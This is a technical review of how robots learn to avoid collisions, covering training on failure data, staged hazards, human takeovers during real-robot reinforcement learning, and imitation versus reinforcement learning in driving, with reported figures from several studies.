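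The team's own version uses failures only to train Q and V, and the policy imitates only actions from successful runs. Suppose some successful runs pass close to a pillar and others pass wide of it, while several failed runs take the close route and hit the pillar. The crashes lower the value of the close route, so the policy gives more weight to the wide one. The policy cannot learn an evasive move that appears in none of the successful runs.

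The team tested the policies on 50 navigation tasks in each of three simulated rooms and repeated the tests three times.

| Training method | Success | Collisions, training room | Collisions, second room | Collisions, third room | Collisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning successes | 82.2% | 5.3% | 3.3% | 30.7% | 13.1% ± 3.7 |
| Offline RL on successes | 83.3% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 27.4% | 12.3% ± 2.7 |
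| Offline RL, failures mixed in | 80.8% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 32.4% | 14.8% ± 3.0 |
| Offline RL, failures train only values | 85.3% | 4.7% | 2.7% | 25.3% | 10.9% ± 1.6 |

The last method had the fewest collisions in every room. It also had the most successes, so it did not avoid collisions by staying still. But the differences are small. Its collision rate works out to 49 collisions in 450 runs, against 59 for cloning. If the two policies were equally safe and the runs were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The comparison with offline RL trained on successes better isolates the effect of the failure data, and that gap is only 1.4 percentage points, with overlapping spreads.

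The poor result for mixed-in failures is also hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues trained the values in their own version, they drew only 1.5% of the samples from failed runs, to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. Simple mixing presumably drew the full 10% from failed runs. The mixed version may have done worse because it imitated crashes, because its training data included too many of them, or both.

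The "demonstrations" came from a policy trained by RL, presumably with many collisions during training, so even the datasets without failures depend partly on earlier failures. The crashes also came from the same policy in the same room, so they show what happens when the robot departs slightly from the successful runs. Human demonstrations rarely come with such a well-matched set of crashes.

The team tested the policies on physical robots, using a wheeled robot in three layouts and a four-legged robot in a fourth. The policy whose values were learned from failures reached its goals and avoided a pedestrian who suddenly appeared, while the others collided or got stuck. The team shows the robots' paths but gives no collision rates.

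### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

Gandhi and colleagues had collected failures on hardware nine years earlier, using a cheap hobby drone with a protective hull in 20 indoor spaces. The drone picked a random direction, flew straight until it hit something, returned to its starting point and picked another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in about 40 hours of flying. The team then used an early version of the learned policy to collect harder examples, in which the drone crashed only when the policy made a mistake.

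The drone's accelerometer registered each impact, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The team treated the first images of each flight as safe for flying forward and the last images before impact as unsafe, and ignored those in between. A neural network learned to tell the two groups apart. In use, it rates the whole camera image and separate crops of the left and right sides for safety. If straight ahead looks safe, the drone flies forward and steers towards the better-rated side. Otherwise it stops and turns until the view ahead looks safe.

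The team tested the drone in six spaces, two of them from the training data, with five flights in each. It flew about two to nine times as far before a collision as a drone steered by a network that estimates depth from images. The largest gap was in a corridor with a glass door, where it averaged 27.9 m and the depth-based drone averaged 3.1 m. Glass makes a depth network overestimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, whereas the crash data included collisions with glass. Human pilots who saw only the drone's camera image flew further than the learned policy in four of the six spaces. The policy flew further than they did in a narrow hallway, with and without chairs.

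These results show that crashes can teach a drone to avoid obstacles, but not that crashes are necessary, because the team did not train a policy on the same amount of safe flight near walls. The crashes served mainly as distance measurements, showing which images were taken close to an obstacle. A range sensor could have supplied most of those labels without contact, although such sensors can also fail on glass.

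Later research has extracted more detail from each crash. *Collision Replay* (2021) predicts how many steps remain before a collision. It also did slightly better than a copy of the drone method at the original task of judging whether a collision was near or far. It scored 0.86 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect, when "near" meant within two steps, and 0.66 against 0.62 when it meant within eight. *FPV-CRASH* (2026) is a dataset for finding the moment of a crash in drone videos.

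### Staged hazards for a robot arm

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. Its policy is a world-action model, which predicts future camera images as well as actions. The policy proposes 16 commands at a time and predicts images of the result before the robot moves. Also before the robot moves, a small separate network called Safe-Guard estimates the risk. If the risk is too high, the robot backs away and the policy tries again.

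Safe-Guard learns from failures that an automated system produces. The system takes a moment from a successful simulated run and alters the next commands. For example, it may aim the gripper below the tabletop or open it slightly so that an object slips. It then carries out the altered commands and labels them by what happens, so an alteration that causes no harm counts as safe. In one check, the team ran two fixed sequences of commands 160 times in total, with objects in different places. The robot made contact in 79 runs, which shows that the same movement can be safe in one layout and dangerous in another.

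The final dataset has 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 are hazardous. All but 258 come from simulation, where eight graphics processors can produce about 1,000 examples in two and a half hours.

One detector learned only from safe examples and treats anything unfamiliar as risky. On 1,352 new simulated examples, it caught 39% of the hazards and raised false alarms on 11% of the safe cases. Safe-Guard caught 93%, with false alarms on 8%. But Safe-Guard had an advantage, because the same system generated both its training data and these hazards.

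Letting the policy make its own mistakes is a fairer test. In 400 simulated runs without a monitor, 108 contained a hazard. The detector trained on safe examples reduced this to 79. A version of Safe-Guard without predicted images, which received the same inputs as that detector but had trained on failures, reduced it to 65, and the full version reduced it to 39. All three monitors rejected about 7% of the proposed movements. The drop from 79 to 65 is the best estimate of the effect of training on failures, but it is small enough to be due to chance. The drop from 65 to 39 came from predicting the outcome, although Safe-Guard also needed failure data to learn which predicted outcomes were bad.

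Failure data helped less with types of failure it did not include. In tests that each left one type of hazard out of training, Safe-Guard caught an average of 61% of the hazards of that type. It did best on collisions with the table (78%) and worst on objects that gradually slipped from the gripper (44%).

The hardware test used a UR7e arm and three staged hazards: a bottle in the arm's path, a cup near the edge of the table, and an approach that aimed 3 cm too low. The team ran 20 layouts for each hazard and 60 control layouts without a hazard. Two observers judged the runs without knowing which monitor was on. They counted toppled bottles, fallen cups and contacts with the table above 15 newtons.

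| Monitor | Hazards in 60 runs | False alarms in 60 controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | not applicable |
| Collision check from a depth camera | 19 | 9 |
| Safe-Guard, simulated examples only | 25 | 7 |
| Safe-Guard, real examples only | 23 | 12 |
| Safe-Guard, simulated and real examples | 6 | 3 |

The arm also completed its task in 44 of the 60 hazard layouts with the final version, compared with 18 without a monitor. The real examples used a mug and a box, while the tests used a bottle, a cup and the bare table, so Safe-Guard had generalized beyond its training objects. The low approach was an easier test, because the team had created training failures in the same way. The results do not show that real failures are less useful than simulated ones, because the version trained only on real examples had just 196 of them, from eight recordings.

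False alarms were more common in simulation. Only 178 of the 9,936 movements the policy proposed were hazardous. Safe-Guard stopped 146 of those, but it also stopped 520 safe ones, so nearly four in five alarms were false. The share was this high because hazards were rare, even though Safe-Guard stopped only about 5% of safe movements. In an earlier set of runs, each false alarm caused a retreat of about 1.4 seconds. On five ordinary tasks with the real arm, the robot succeeded about as often with the monitor on (148 of 200 runs) as with it off (151).

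Shan and colleagues offer no safety guarantee. They warn that a model that cannot predict a hazard may both generate the dangerous movement and classify it as safe. On the real arm, the predicted images blur after about 0.3 seconds.

### Learning from bad demonstrations

Some failures are already on record. For example, a company that collects driving data will have recordings of people running red lights. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes using such data as "anti-imitation": the robot collects reward while keeping its behaviour as different as possible from a bad demonstrator's. The method in *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) doesn't need a known reward. It learns from bad demonstrations and a pool of unlabelled recordings that may be good or bad.

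A similar method by the same team reduced unsafe behaviour but also lowered the reward. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) looks for a reward function that scores the bad demonstrations low and other behaviour high, then clones the unlabelled recordings, giving more weight to actions that the learned values favour. In one experiment, the unlabelled pool held 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe runs of Safety Gym tasks. On a button-pressing task, cloning the whole pool gave an average cost of 118.7 and a reward of 29.2. UNIQ cut the cost to 19.1, but the reward fell to 10.3. On a simpler goal-reaching task, the cost fell from 48.8 to 27.1 and the reward only from 27.1 to 23.4.

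The likely reason is that most high-reward runs in the button task were also unsafe, so avoiding the bad demonstrations meant avoiding the behaviour that earned reward. Hoang and colleagues note that a bad run can contain good actions. If a delivery robot drives well for 95 steps and then hits a door frame, labelling the whole run as bad penalises those 95 steps too. In some tests, their method violated safety constraints less than cloning safe demonstrations alone. This supports including failures in the training data, though a robot can also reduce collisions by attempting less.

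Good demonstrations can limit this problem. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, train a policy to minimise

D(d‖d_good) − α D(d‖d_bad).

Here d describes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, and D is KL divergence. The first term pulls the policy towards the good demonstrations, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. The objective is provably convex as long as α is at most 1, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

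Suppose there are two gaps between shelves. Good runs use each gap half the time, while 80% of bad runs use the left-hand one. The policy also uses each gap half the time when α = 0, but it uses the right-hand gap 80% of the time when α = 0.5. It still never takes a route that is missing from the good runs, so the failures only help it choose between routes that appear in them.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) tries to find the bad steps within a bad run. Its network gives every step a cost between 0 and 1 and adds these up over the run. Training pushes the totals for labelled bad runs above those for unlabelled runs. If both kinds of run include the drive down the corridor, but the bad ones more often cut the corner by the door frame, the network can best separate the totals by assigning the cost to cutting the corner. The policy then learns to imitate the unlabelled runs while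 keeping its expected cost within a limit. The method assumes that the unlabelled runs are safer on average than the labelled bad ones, and the evidence for it comes from simulation.

### What kind of failure the robot learns from

In the drone's second round of flights, the failures were the policy's own mistakes. Such failures show where the current policy goes wrong, but the robot has to have the accidents first. A robot that learns from its own failures can benefit even from a bad expert. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated vehicle crossing slippery ice full of holes, guided by a planner that ignores the slipping and never reaches the other side. A learner that could depart from the planner's route and experience the holes reached the goal in 98.5% of runs. A learner that first cloned the planner and then trained with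 RL never reached it.

Staged failures let researchers choose the place, speed and object, so they can keep the damage small. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed staged violations from the start of training, Recovery RL did much worse. But researchers can only stage the failures they think of, and Safe-Guard's results show how much missing hazard types matter.

Simulation makes both kinds of example easy to produce, but in the UR7e tests, adding fewer than 200 real training examples to the simulated ones made a large difference.

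Labelling existing recordings causes no new accidents, but the recordings may come from a different robot or not show clearly which action caused a failure. A person who takes over just before a crash provides another kind of label, which marks the danger without requiring a collision.

### What good behaviour can reveal

Zhang, Chou and Chiu can learn constraints from safe data alone because good behaviour reveals a constraint when the expert visibly gives something up to obey it. Good behaviour can also show a clearance worth copying, even if nobody knows how much of it is necessary.

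Demonstrations reveal little about limits that the expert never had a reason to approach. For example, a person who always grips a cup firmly does not show how loose the grip can get before the cup falls. Some of these limits would be unacceptable to violate physically, so Shan and colleagues used simulation to produce examples of a knife touching a person's hand.

None of these studies separates the effect of failures from the effect of having more data near obstacles. A run that ends in a crash also records the approach to the obstacle, and that alone may help. To separate the two effects, researchers could collect human demonstrations of one task and build several datasets of equal size. The first would contain only typical careful runs. The second would replace a tenth of those runs with safe ones that pass very close to obstacles or recover from a deliberate push. The others would replace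 the same tenth with the robot's own crashes, staged crashes or simulated crashes. The researchers would train the same algorithm several times on each dataset and test the policies in familiar rooms, in new rooms and with weaker brakes.

If the close passes and recoveries reduced collisions as much as the crashes did, the robot would not have needed the crashes. If the crashes reduced collisions clearly more, especially in new rooms or with weaker brakes, that would be strong evidence for including failures in the training data. The test would need about 8,000 independent runs per policy to reliably distinguish a collision rate of 12.3% from one of 10.9%, the gap in the navigation study. At a minute per run, that is over 130 hours of driving for each policy. On hardware, researchers could more realistically look for a halving of the collision rate, which takes about 350 runs per policy.

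## Learning on real robots with people intervening

The drone that crashed 11,500 times was cheap and flew in a protective hull, but a robot arm can break a glass or its own gripper in one crash. Researchers who train arms on hardware therefore often have a person watch and take over before something goes wrong. Supporters of online interaction expect this to keep damage small, especially if the robot starts from demonstrations and needs only minutes or hours of practice. Sceptics reply that people react late and cannot watch a whole fleet of robots.

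Settling this requires measuring both how much the policy improves and how often the robot hits something while it practises. Three studies from autumn 2026 measure the improvement carefully, but their results do not include collision rates.

### The training loop

Much of this research builds on HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues released in 2024. It trained robot arms on tasks such as precise assembly in 1 to 2.5 hours each, with near-perfect success. The reward came from a classifier that recognised a completed task. The software it extends, SERL, limits contact force. Its controller acts like a spring between the arm and the commanded position, and caps how far ahead of the arm that position can be. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a cap of 1 cm, for example, an arm pressing on an obstacle would push with about 10 newtons, whatever the policy commanded. The cap doesn't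 remove the force of the initial impact.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, use a similar loop for vision-language-action models:

1. **Start from demonstrations.** The team fine-tunes a model on 200 to 900 demonstrations of the task and then freezes it. An operator also records about 20 runs with corrections.
2. **Act.** The frozen model proposes the next commands, and a small network trained by RL adjusts them.
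3. **Let a person take over.** The operator takes control when the robot is about to fail in a way it cannot recover from.
4. **Store the data.** Every step goes into one store, and the steps under human control also go into a second.
5. **Update the policy.** Each training batch takes half its samples from each store.
6. **Reset.** The run ends, and a person or an automatic routine restores the scene for the next one.

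The fifth step weights interventions heavily. If the operator controls the robot 10% of the time, corrected steps make up all of one half of each batch and a tenth of the other half, or 55% of the batch. The policy therefore gets plenty of training on difficult moments, but any mistakes in the corrections also appear more than five times as often in training as in the run.

### What a takeover can teach

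Suppose a supervisor watches the braking robot drive at the wall at 1 m/s, takes over at 0.3 m and brakes.

The algorithm can copy the correction. HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, does this by adding the person's actions to the training data. The robot learns to brake at 0.3 m but, as with any safe demonstration, it doesn't learn how much later it could have braked safely.

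Another option is to treat the takeover as evidence that the preceding actions were bad. The algorithm subtracts reward at the moment of the takeover, and RL passes the penalty back to earlier actions, much as a safety critic learns from a crash. The robot can then learn to avoid trouble even if the supervisor drives poorly. But the boundary it learns depends on how cautious the supervisor is. A supervisor who always steps in 1 m from the wall would teach the robot to stop four times as far away as it needs to.

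A person can also take over only to prevent harm, by blocking a dangerous action before the robot crashes. The log then records that the action was forbidden in that state. Saunders and colleagues tested this on Atari games instead of robots in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched an RL agent for about four hours and blocked catastrophic actions. The team then trained a classifier, called a blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.

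The blocker prevented all of the simple catastrophes without harming the agent's learning, whereas an agent trained by ordinary RL eventually forgot to avoid them. The blocker also reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but missed some, because the agent found situations that the blocker misclassified.

A blocker can score well on test data and still have this problem. Suppose it misses one dangerous action in a thousand. If an agent attempts 10,000 dangerous actions at random, about ten get through. If one of those ten earns reward, training makes the agent repeat it, and the blocker misses it each time. Saunders and colleagues also concluded that their version would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments.

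### Late and inconsistent takeovers

If the supervisor takes half a second to react, the braking robot travels 0.5 m before the brakes come on. The supervisor therefore has to notice the danger at least 0.75 m from the wall. If they notice it at 0.6 m, the robot starts braking at 0.1 m and hits the wall at about 0.77 m/s. An algorithm that copies corrections would treat this late braking as an expert example. Penalising the actions before the takeover is more useful, because the mistake was made then.

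RECAP, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in November 2025, uses both the outcome of a run and the corrections made during it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapted version. The robot loses one point at every step and extra points if the run fails, so a value network learns to predict how quickly the robot will succeed. The algorithm labels actions as good if they improve this prediction enough, and the policy learns to produce actions with that label. However, the algorithm always labels a person's actions as good, whatever the value network predicts, so the late braking would count as good too.

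When Yu and colleagues copy corrections with HG-DAgger, they discard the start of each takeover because people hesitate or move abruptly as they take control. They keep only successful runs, and normally only stretches with a full second of human commands. These filters make sense for a task like inserting a plug, but they could remove an emergency stop, the most useful part of a takeover, from the training data because the braking robot needs only half a second to stop.

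Operators also differ in skill. When six of them packed a phone into its box by remote control, their success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. Training with too few people or robots can make a policy much worse. HG-DAgger training with one robot reduced success at assembling a stool from 63% to 2%, while training with eight robots raised it to 80%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the single-robot policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With 16 robots, success fell back to 63%, possibly because people could not supervise so many well, although the data had also changed.

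BEE tries to allow for inconsistent corrections. A separate network predicts how the operator would correct each proposed command and how much such corrections vary. For a command made up of D numbers, let aᵢ be the policy's choice for number i, âᵢ the predicted correction and σᵢ its standard deviation. In a task that involved plugging in a phone charger, training aimed to satisfy

(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²/σᵢ² ≤ 0.3.

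The corrections were spread about three times as widely at the most variable of the arm's seven joints as at the most consistent one. The policy could therefore depart about three times as far from the prediction at the most variable joint for the same penalty, which suited the task. Copying the corrections directly with DAgger lowered the success rate from 90% to 63%, while BEE raised it to 100%.

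The rule could fail near an obstacle, though, because averaging causes the same problem as in behaviour cloning. If the operator passes 5 cm to the left of a cup's centre as often as 5 cm to the right, the network may predict a path straight through the cup, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If sideways position were the only number in the command, the rule would keep the gripper within 2.7 cm of the cup's centre. None of the tasks tested this situation, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the predicted variation is less reliable where corrections are sparse.

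### What current systems measure

Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train robots to make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But a failure here means an unfinished task, so the lower rate doesn't show that the robots hit fewer things. The penalty for every step also favours speed, and so favours leaving little clearance.

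Zhao and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on three real tasks, with 70 practice runs for each. Success at hanging a snack packet on a rack rose from 0% to 85%, and success at aligning a cloth with a frame rose from 37% to 90%. The operator was in control for 17% of the snack training and 65% of the cloth training, so even if the cloth training caused no damage, that would be mostly because of the operator. HIL-SERL never succeeded at the snack task in the same number of runs, and the operator had to control the robot more than 90% of the time. HIL-SERL was at a disadvantage because it doesn't start from a pretrained vision-language-action model.

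Other robots practise without interventions. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, September 2026) addressed the delay caused by large models. The team's model took 67 milliseconds to choose its actions, and for three of the four tasks they added another 100 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or a slower computer. At 1 m/s, the braking robot would travel 17 cm in 167 milliseconds, so it would need 42 cm to stop instead of 25 cm.

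Their system lets the large model plan ahead while the robot is moving. Just before the robot acts, a small network adjusts the plan using the latest camera images, and a critic picks the most promising version. With at most ten minutes of practice per task, average success rose from 42% to 97%. The tasks were picking a block off a rotating plate, balancing a ball, kicking a ball past a moving defender and taking an object from another robot arm. On the last task, the robot practiced for less than three minutes and succeeded in all 30 trials.

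Such short training strengthens the supporters' case, because a robot that practises for ten minutes has few chances to break anything. The head start from demonstrations matters, since a method that trained a new policy with the same demonstrations and practice limit, but without the pretrained model, averaged only 15%. Faster reactions should also help a robot avoid moving obstacles, but Dong and colleagues reward only task success. A robot whose gripper bumps the other arm still earns the full reward if it takes the object.

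Yu and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots sharing one policy. After an initial phase with demonstrations and takeovers, the robots practised on their own. Operators labelled each run as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger. The policy learned to copy only actions from successful runs. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the run and searched the successful runs for similar moments. It then trained the policy on those moments more often.

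Failures therefore determine what the policy practises, but it never trains on the failed actions. With 16 robots, the policy packed phones successfully in 87% of trials, compared with 64% without the search. With 96 robots, success rose from 79% to 98%, measured on two robots that had not taken part in training.

An unwanted contact affects this training only if it changes the operator's label or the robot's later actions. In the final tests, knocking over the vase counted as a failure in the flower-arranging task, as did poking the table in the stool-assembly task. The rules for phone packing don't cover collisions, so the 98% success rate could include runs in which an arm bumped the table.

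The table compares what the three autumn studies report.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice per task | 70 runs | Up to 10 minutes | 7 to 8 hours, with up to 96 robots |
| Role of people during practice | Take over when needed | Reset some scenes | Label runs, reset scenes, watch for danger |
| Reward or label | Task completion, or alignment of the cloth | Task completion | Success or failure of the run |
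| Contact or clearance in the reward | No | No | Only if it affects the label |
| Limits on motion | Penalty for departing from the model's proposal | Small maximum change to each command | Joint limits |
| Collision count | None | None | None |

The limits in the first two columns keep the robot near the behaviour it learned from demonstrations. They don't cap force or speed, and a small change to a command can still make the robot hit a nearby glass.

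The fleet could have provided unusually strong evidence about collisions, because its 96 robots completed 9,834 phone-packing runs in one day. If one run in a thousand had damaged something, there would have been about ten accidents. If someone had checked every run and found no damage, the 95% upper bound on the damage rate would have been about 1 in 3,300. That bound assumes the runs were independent, though the policy kept changing during the day.

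Yu and colleagues logged 30 faults that interrupted robots. Nineteen began with a computer or network problem and nine with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors. The 1.3% of robot time lost to faults doesn't measure damage, because the researchers don't say whether a collision caused any of the faults, and a robot can break a customer's phone without interrupting its own work.

### Carrying on after a collision

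Navigation researchers usually end a training run at the first collision and move the robot to a new starting point, which takes it away from the place where it most needs practice. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (May 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens if the robot can carry on after a collision.

Their simulated robot earned 10 points for reaching its goal and lost 10 for a collision. After the first collision it stayed where it was and tried again, and only the second triggered a reset. The learning algorithm still treated each collision as the end of a run when calculating values, so that later success couldn't offset the penalty. For example, if the robot could expect 9 more points after a collision and the discount factor was 0.99, counting those points would raise the collision's value from −10 to −10 + 0.99 × 9, or about −1.1.

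Policies trained this way reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than policies trained with immediate resets. After 50,000 training steps, they succeeded in 80% of trials in an unfamiliar layout, compared with 74% for policies trained with immediate resets. When the robot could collide up to 50 times before a reset, however, its success rate stayed below that of immediate resets throughout training, probably because it kept repeating the same collisions.

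All of this training took place in simulation. On hardware, letting the robot continue after a collision would save someone from having to move it each time, but each extra attempt could cause another collision. In a version that filtered repetitive collisions out of the training data, the robot collided 231 times when the limit was two collisions per run and 5,587 times when it was 50. Wang and colleagues don't give the total for immediate resets, so it is unclear whether faster learning prevents more collisions than the extra attempts add. They tested the trained policies on two wheeled robots and a four-legged one. The new policies reached their goals in rooms where the old ones collided or got stuck, but the team reports only individual demonstrations and gives no collision rates.

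### Simulated collisions and real ones

One reason to accept collisions on hardware is that simulators predict them imperfectly. In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated collisions match real ones. A Franka arm struck blocks of three shapes while motion-capture cameras tracked them, and the team adjusted the friction and other contact settings of MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, to fit the real data. Even after this adjustment, MuJoCo predicted the block's motion after impact to within 10% in only 49% to 64% of collisions, depending on the shape. In an example with a square block, it reproduced the loss of forward speed reasonably well but not the loss of spin.

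To improve the predictions, the team trained a neural network on 100,000 simulated collisions and adapted it with ten real ones. This raised the share of accurate predictions to between 54% and 76%. A network trained only on the ten real collisions was accurate 36% to 42% of the time, so the simulated data helped despite its errors.

The team then used RL to train policies that pushed a block along a route by hitting it repeatedly, with a 10-point penalty if the block left a marked area. On the real arm, policies trained in ordinary MuJoCo completed 7 of 30 trials, while those trained with the improved collision model completed 18. He and colleagues note that a strike that looks stable in simulation can send the real block out of the area. A policy can therefore obey a constraint in simulation but break it on hardware because the simulator models the impact inaccurately.

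These strikes were deliberate, and this kind of error matters less when a robot is trying to avoid contact. To stop before a wall, the braking robot needs an accurate model of its brakes and sensors, but not of how it would bounce. Impact physics matters more when the task involves contact, when the penalty depends on damage, or when the robot keeps going after a bump. In those cases, a better simulator is well worth ten controlled strikes, but each improved model covers only one pair of shapes, so a cluttered kitchen would need many.

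## Which policies avoid collisions in rare and unfamiliar situations

A delivery robot's 100,000 recorded trips might include ten in which a child runs out in front of it and none in which it comes to a glass door. The situation with the child is rare, so the recordings show the right response but give the robot only ten examples to learn it from. The glass door is unfamiliar, so the robot has to rely on something it learned in other situations, such as keeping its distance from anything it can't identify.

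Behaviour cloning averages its loss across the demonstrations, so a policy could get all ten trips with a child wrong and still score very well. Supporters of online interaction expect RL to do better because a simulator can repeat a rare scene thousands of times and penalize each collision in full. Supporters of demonstrations doubt that a collision penalty is enough to teach a robot how to behave among people.

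Besides being rare, near-accident situations are difficult because a small change in conditions can require a different action. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car turning left while a truck hides an oncoming car. If the oncoming car slows down, the turn is safe, but if it is slightly faster, the turning car has to stop. A policy whose actions change smoothly with the situation may choose an action in between and leave the car stranded in the junction. The paper's method clones several driving styles, such as timid and aggressive, and uses RL only to switch between them. In two driving simulators, it was safer and more efficient than imitation alone or any single style.

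### Waymo's hardest scenes

The main historical comparison is *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from the self-driving car company Waymo. It used over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To rank the segments by difficulty, the researchers trained a network to predict which ones would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them. The hardest 1% provided 40,000 segments for training and 1,200 for testing.

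They compared four ways of training a driving policy:

- **Cloning** copies the human's actions from the recordings.
- **Closed-loop imitation** lets the policy drive in simulation and trains it to make its driving resemble the human's. It uses no collision penalty.
- **RL alone** uses only a safety reward.
- **Combined training** uses both the reward and cloning.

The combined method maximises

E_sim[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E_data[log π(a | s)].

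The first term is the discounted reward the policy collects in simulation. The second is the cloning objective, multiplied by a fixed weight λ. Lu and colleagues expected the policy to learn mainly from imitation where recordings are plentiful and mainly from the reward where they are scarce.

The collision part of the reward is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. This penalty is zero at 1 m or more and falls to −1 at contact. A similar penalty applies within 1 m of the road edge.

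The table shows the share of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road. All four policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments, and training on these gave the best results overall. Route progress is the distance the car covered in the unfiltered segments relative to the distance the human driver covered.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unfiltered | Route progress |
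|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1%, combined training failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 40% less often than RL alone. On the unfiltered segments, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combination, although the gap is within the spread between training runs. Closed-loop imitation also got further along the route. Adding RL therefore helped in difficult scenes, as Lu and colleagues expected, but it might not reduce overall failures for a fleet that drives mostly in ordinary traffic. The unfiltered segments come from a separate set of recordings, so their failure rates are not directly comparable with those in the other columns.

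These results concern rare situations more than unfamiliar ones, because the test segments come from the same city as the training data. The ranking is also only a proxy for rarity, because it measures what was hard for a Waymo planner.

### Why RL alone did worse

The reward has no term for progress, so a car that parks more than a metre from everything earns zero, the highest score. The RL-only policy covered only 71% of the human's route, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly more often than the human drivers. Adding the cloning term brought the policy's actions close to those of the human drivers. Imitation teaches the policy the ordinary speeds and lane positions that the reward leaves out.

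The simulator also made RL look worse because other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. In one example, the RL-only policy slowed the car in an intersection and the vehicle behind hit it, though a real driver might have braked.

The same problem affected the combined policy. Lu and colleagues classified 40 of its failures and 40 from closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and six of closed-loop imitation's, a replayed road user hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. If the same shares applied to the hardest 1%, excluding these failures would reduce the failure rates to about 1.6% for the combined policy and 3.6% for closed-loop imitation. That would be too generous, though, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause real accidents.

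The other failures match what each method was trained on. The reward used to train the combined policy covers distances but not traffic rules. That policy clipped objects with the side of the car eight times, compared with 16 for closed-loop imitation, and left the road twice, compared with eight times. But it had seven collisions after moving into a lane it shouldn't have, while closed-loop imitation had none.

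A small reward for progress helped the car travel noticeably farther without making it much less safe, but a large reward led to more failures. As a next step, Lu and colleagues suggest simulating traffic that reacts to the car.

### Driving among copies of itself

In self-play, copies of the policy drive all the vehicles, so the traffic reacts to what each vehicle does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with no human driving data. The simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users in each world. All share one network, but each has its own random reward weights for collisions, traffic rules and comfort, so some drive carefully and others run red lights. A driver can't see the others' weights and has to cope with whatever they do.

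The traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. Gigaflow also discards up to 80% of the experience, including most routine driving on straight roads, and trains on the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

The policy trained on variations of eight synthetic maps, so the real street layouts in two of its three benchmarks were unfamiliar. It outperformed the previous best policy on each benchmark without further training. In Waymax, which recreates scenes recorded by Waymo, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 collisions and attributed 104 to unavoidable behaviour by other vehicles, such as swerving into the car, and 78 to scenes that began with the car already colliding. They judged the remaining five avoidable and the policy's fault.

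In self-play, the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) puts the human rate in the United States at one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, or as often as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. But the self-play figure comes from traffic in which everyone shares the same policy. The Waymax scenes are each under 100 m long, so together they cover less than 4,410 km, and five at-fault collisions amount to at least one per 900 km. That rate overstates the risk of everyday driving, because the scenes include merges and unprotected turns, and faulty sensor data contributed to some of the collisions. The collision rate clearly depends heavily on who else is on the road.

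Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, training two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The better policy collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Scale may explain much of the gap, since the policy's network was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and it trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500.

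Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures in the Waymax simulator. Nearly half happened because the car left too little room beside the road edge or a vehicle it was passing. Their reward penalised contact but not driving too close, and Hao found the same weakness in robot arms. In another simulator, CARLA, the policy sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns that it had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that these turns were too different from anything on the Tartu map.

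The policy also relied on other drivers to cooperate, which limited how well a careful driver could avoid collisions. When it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic, both cars could brake to a stop and stay there. During training, 49% of collisions involved at least one careless driver, meaning one with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19% of pairs include such a driver.

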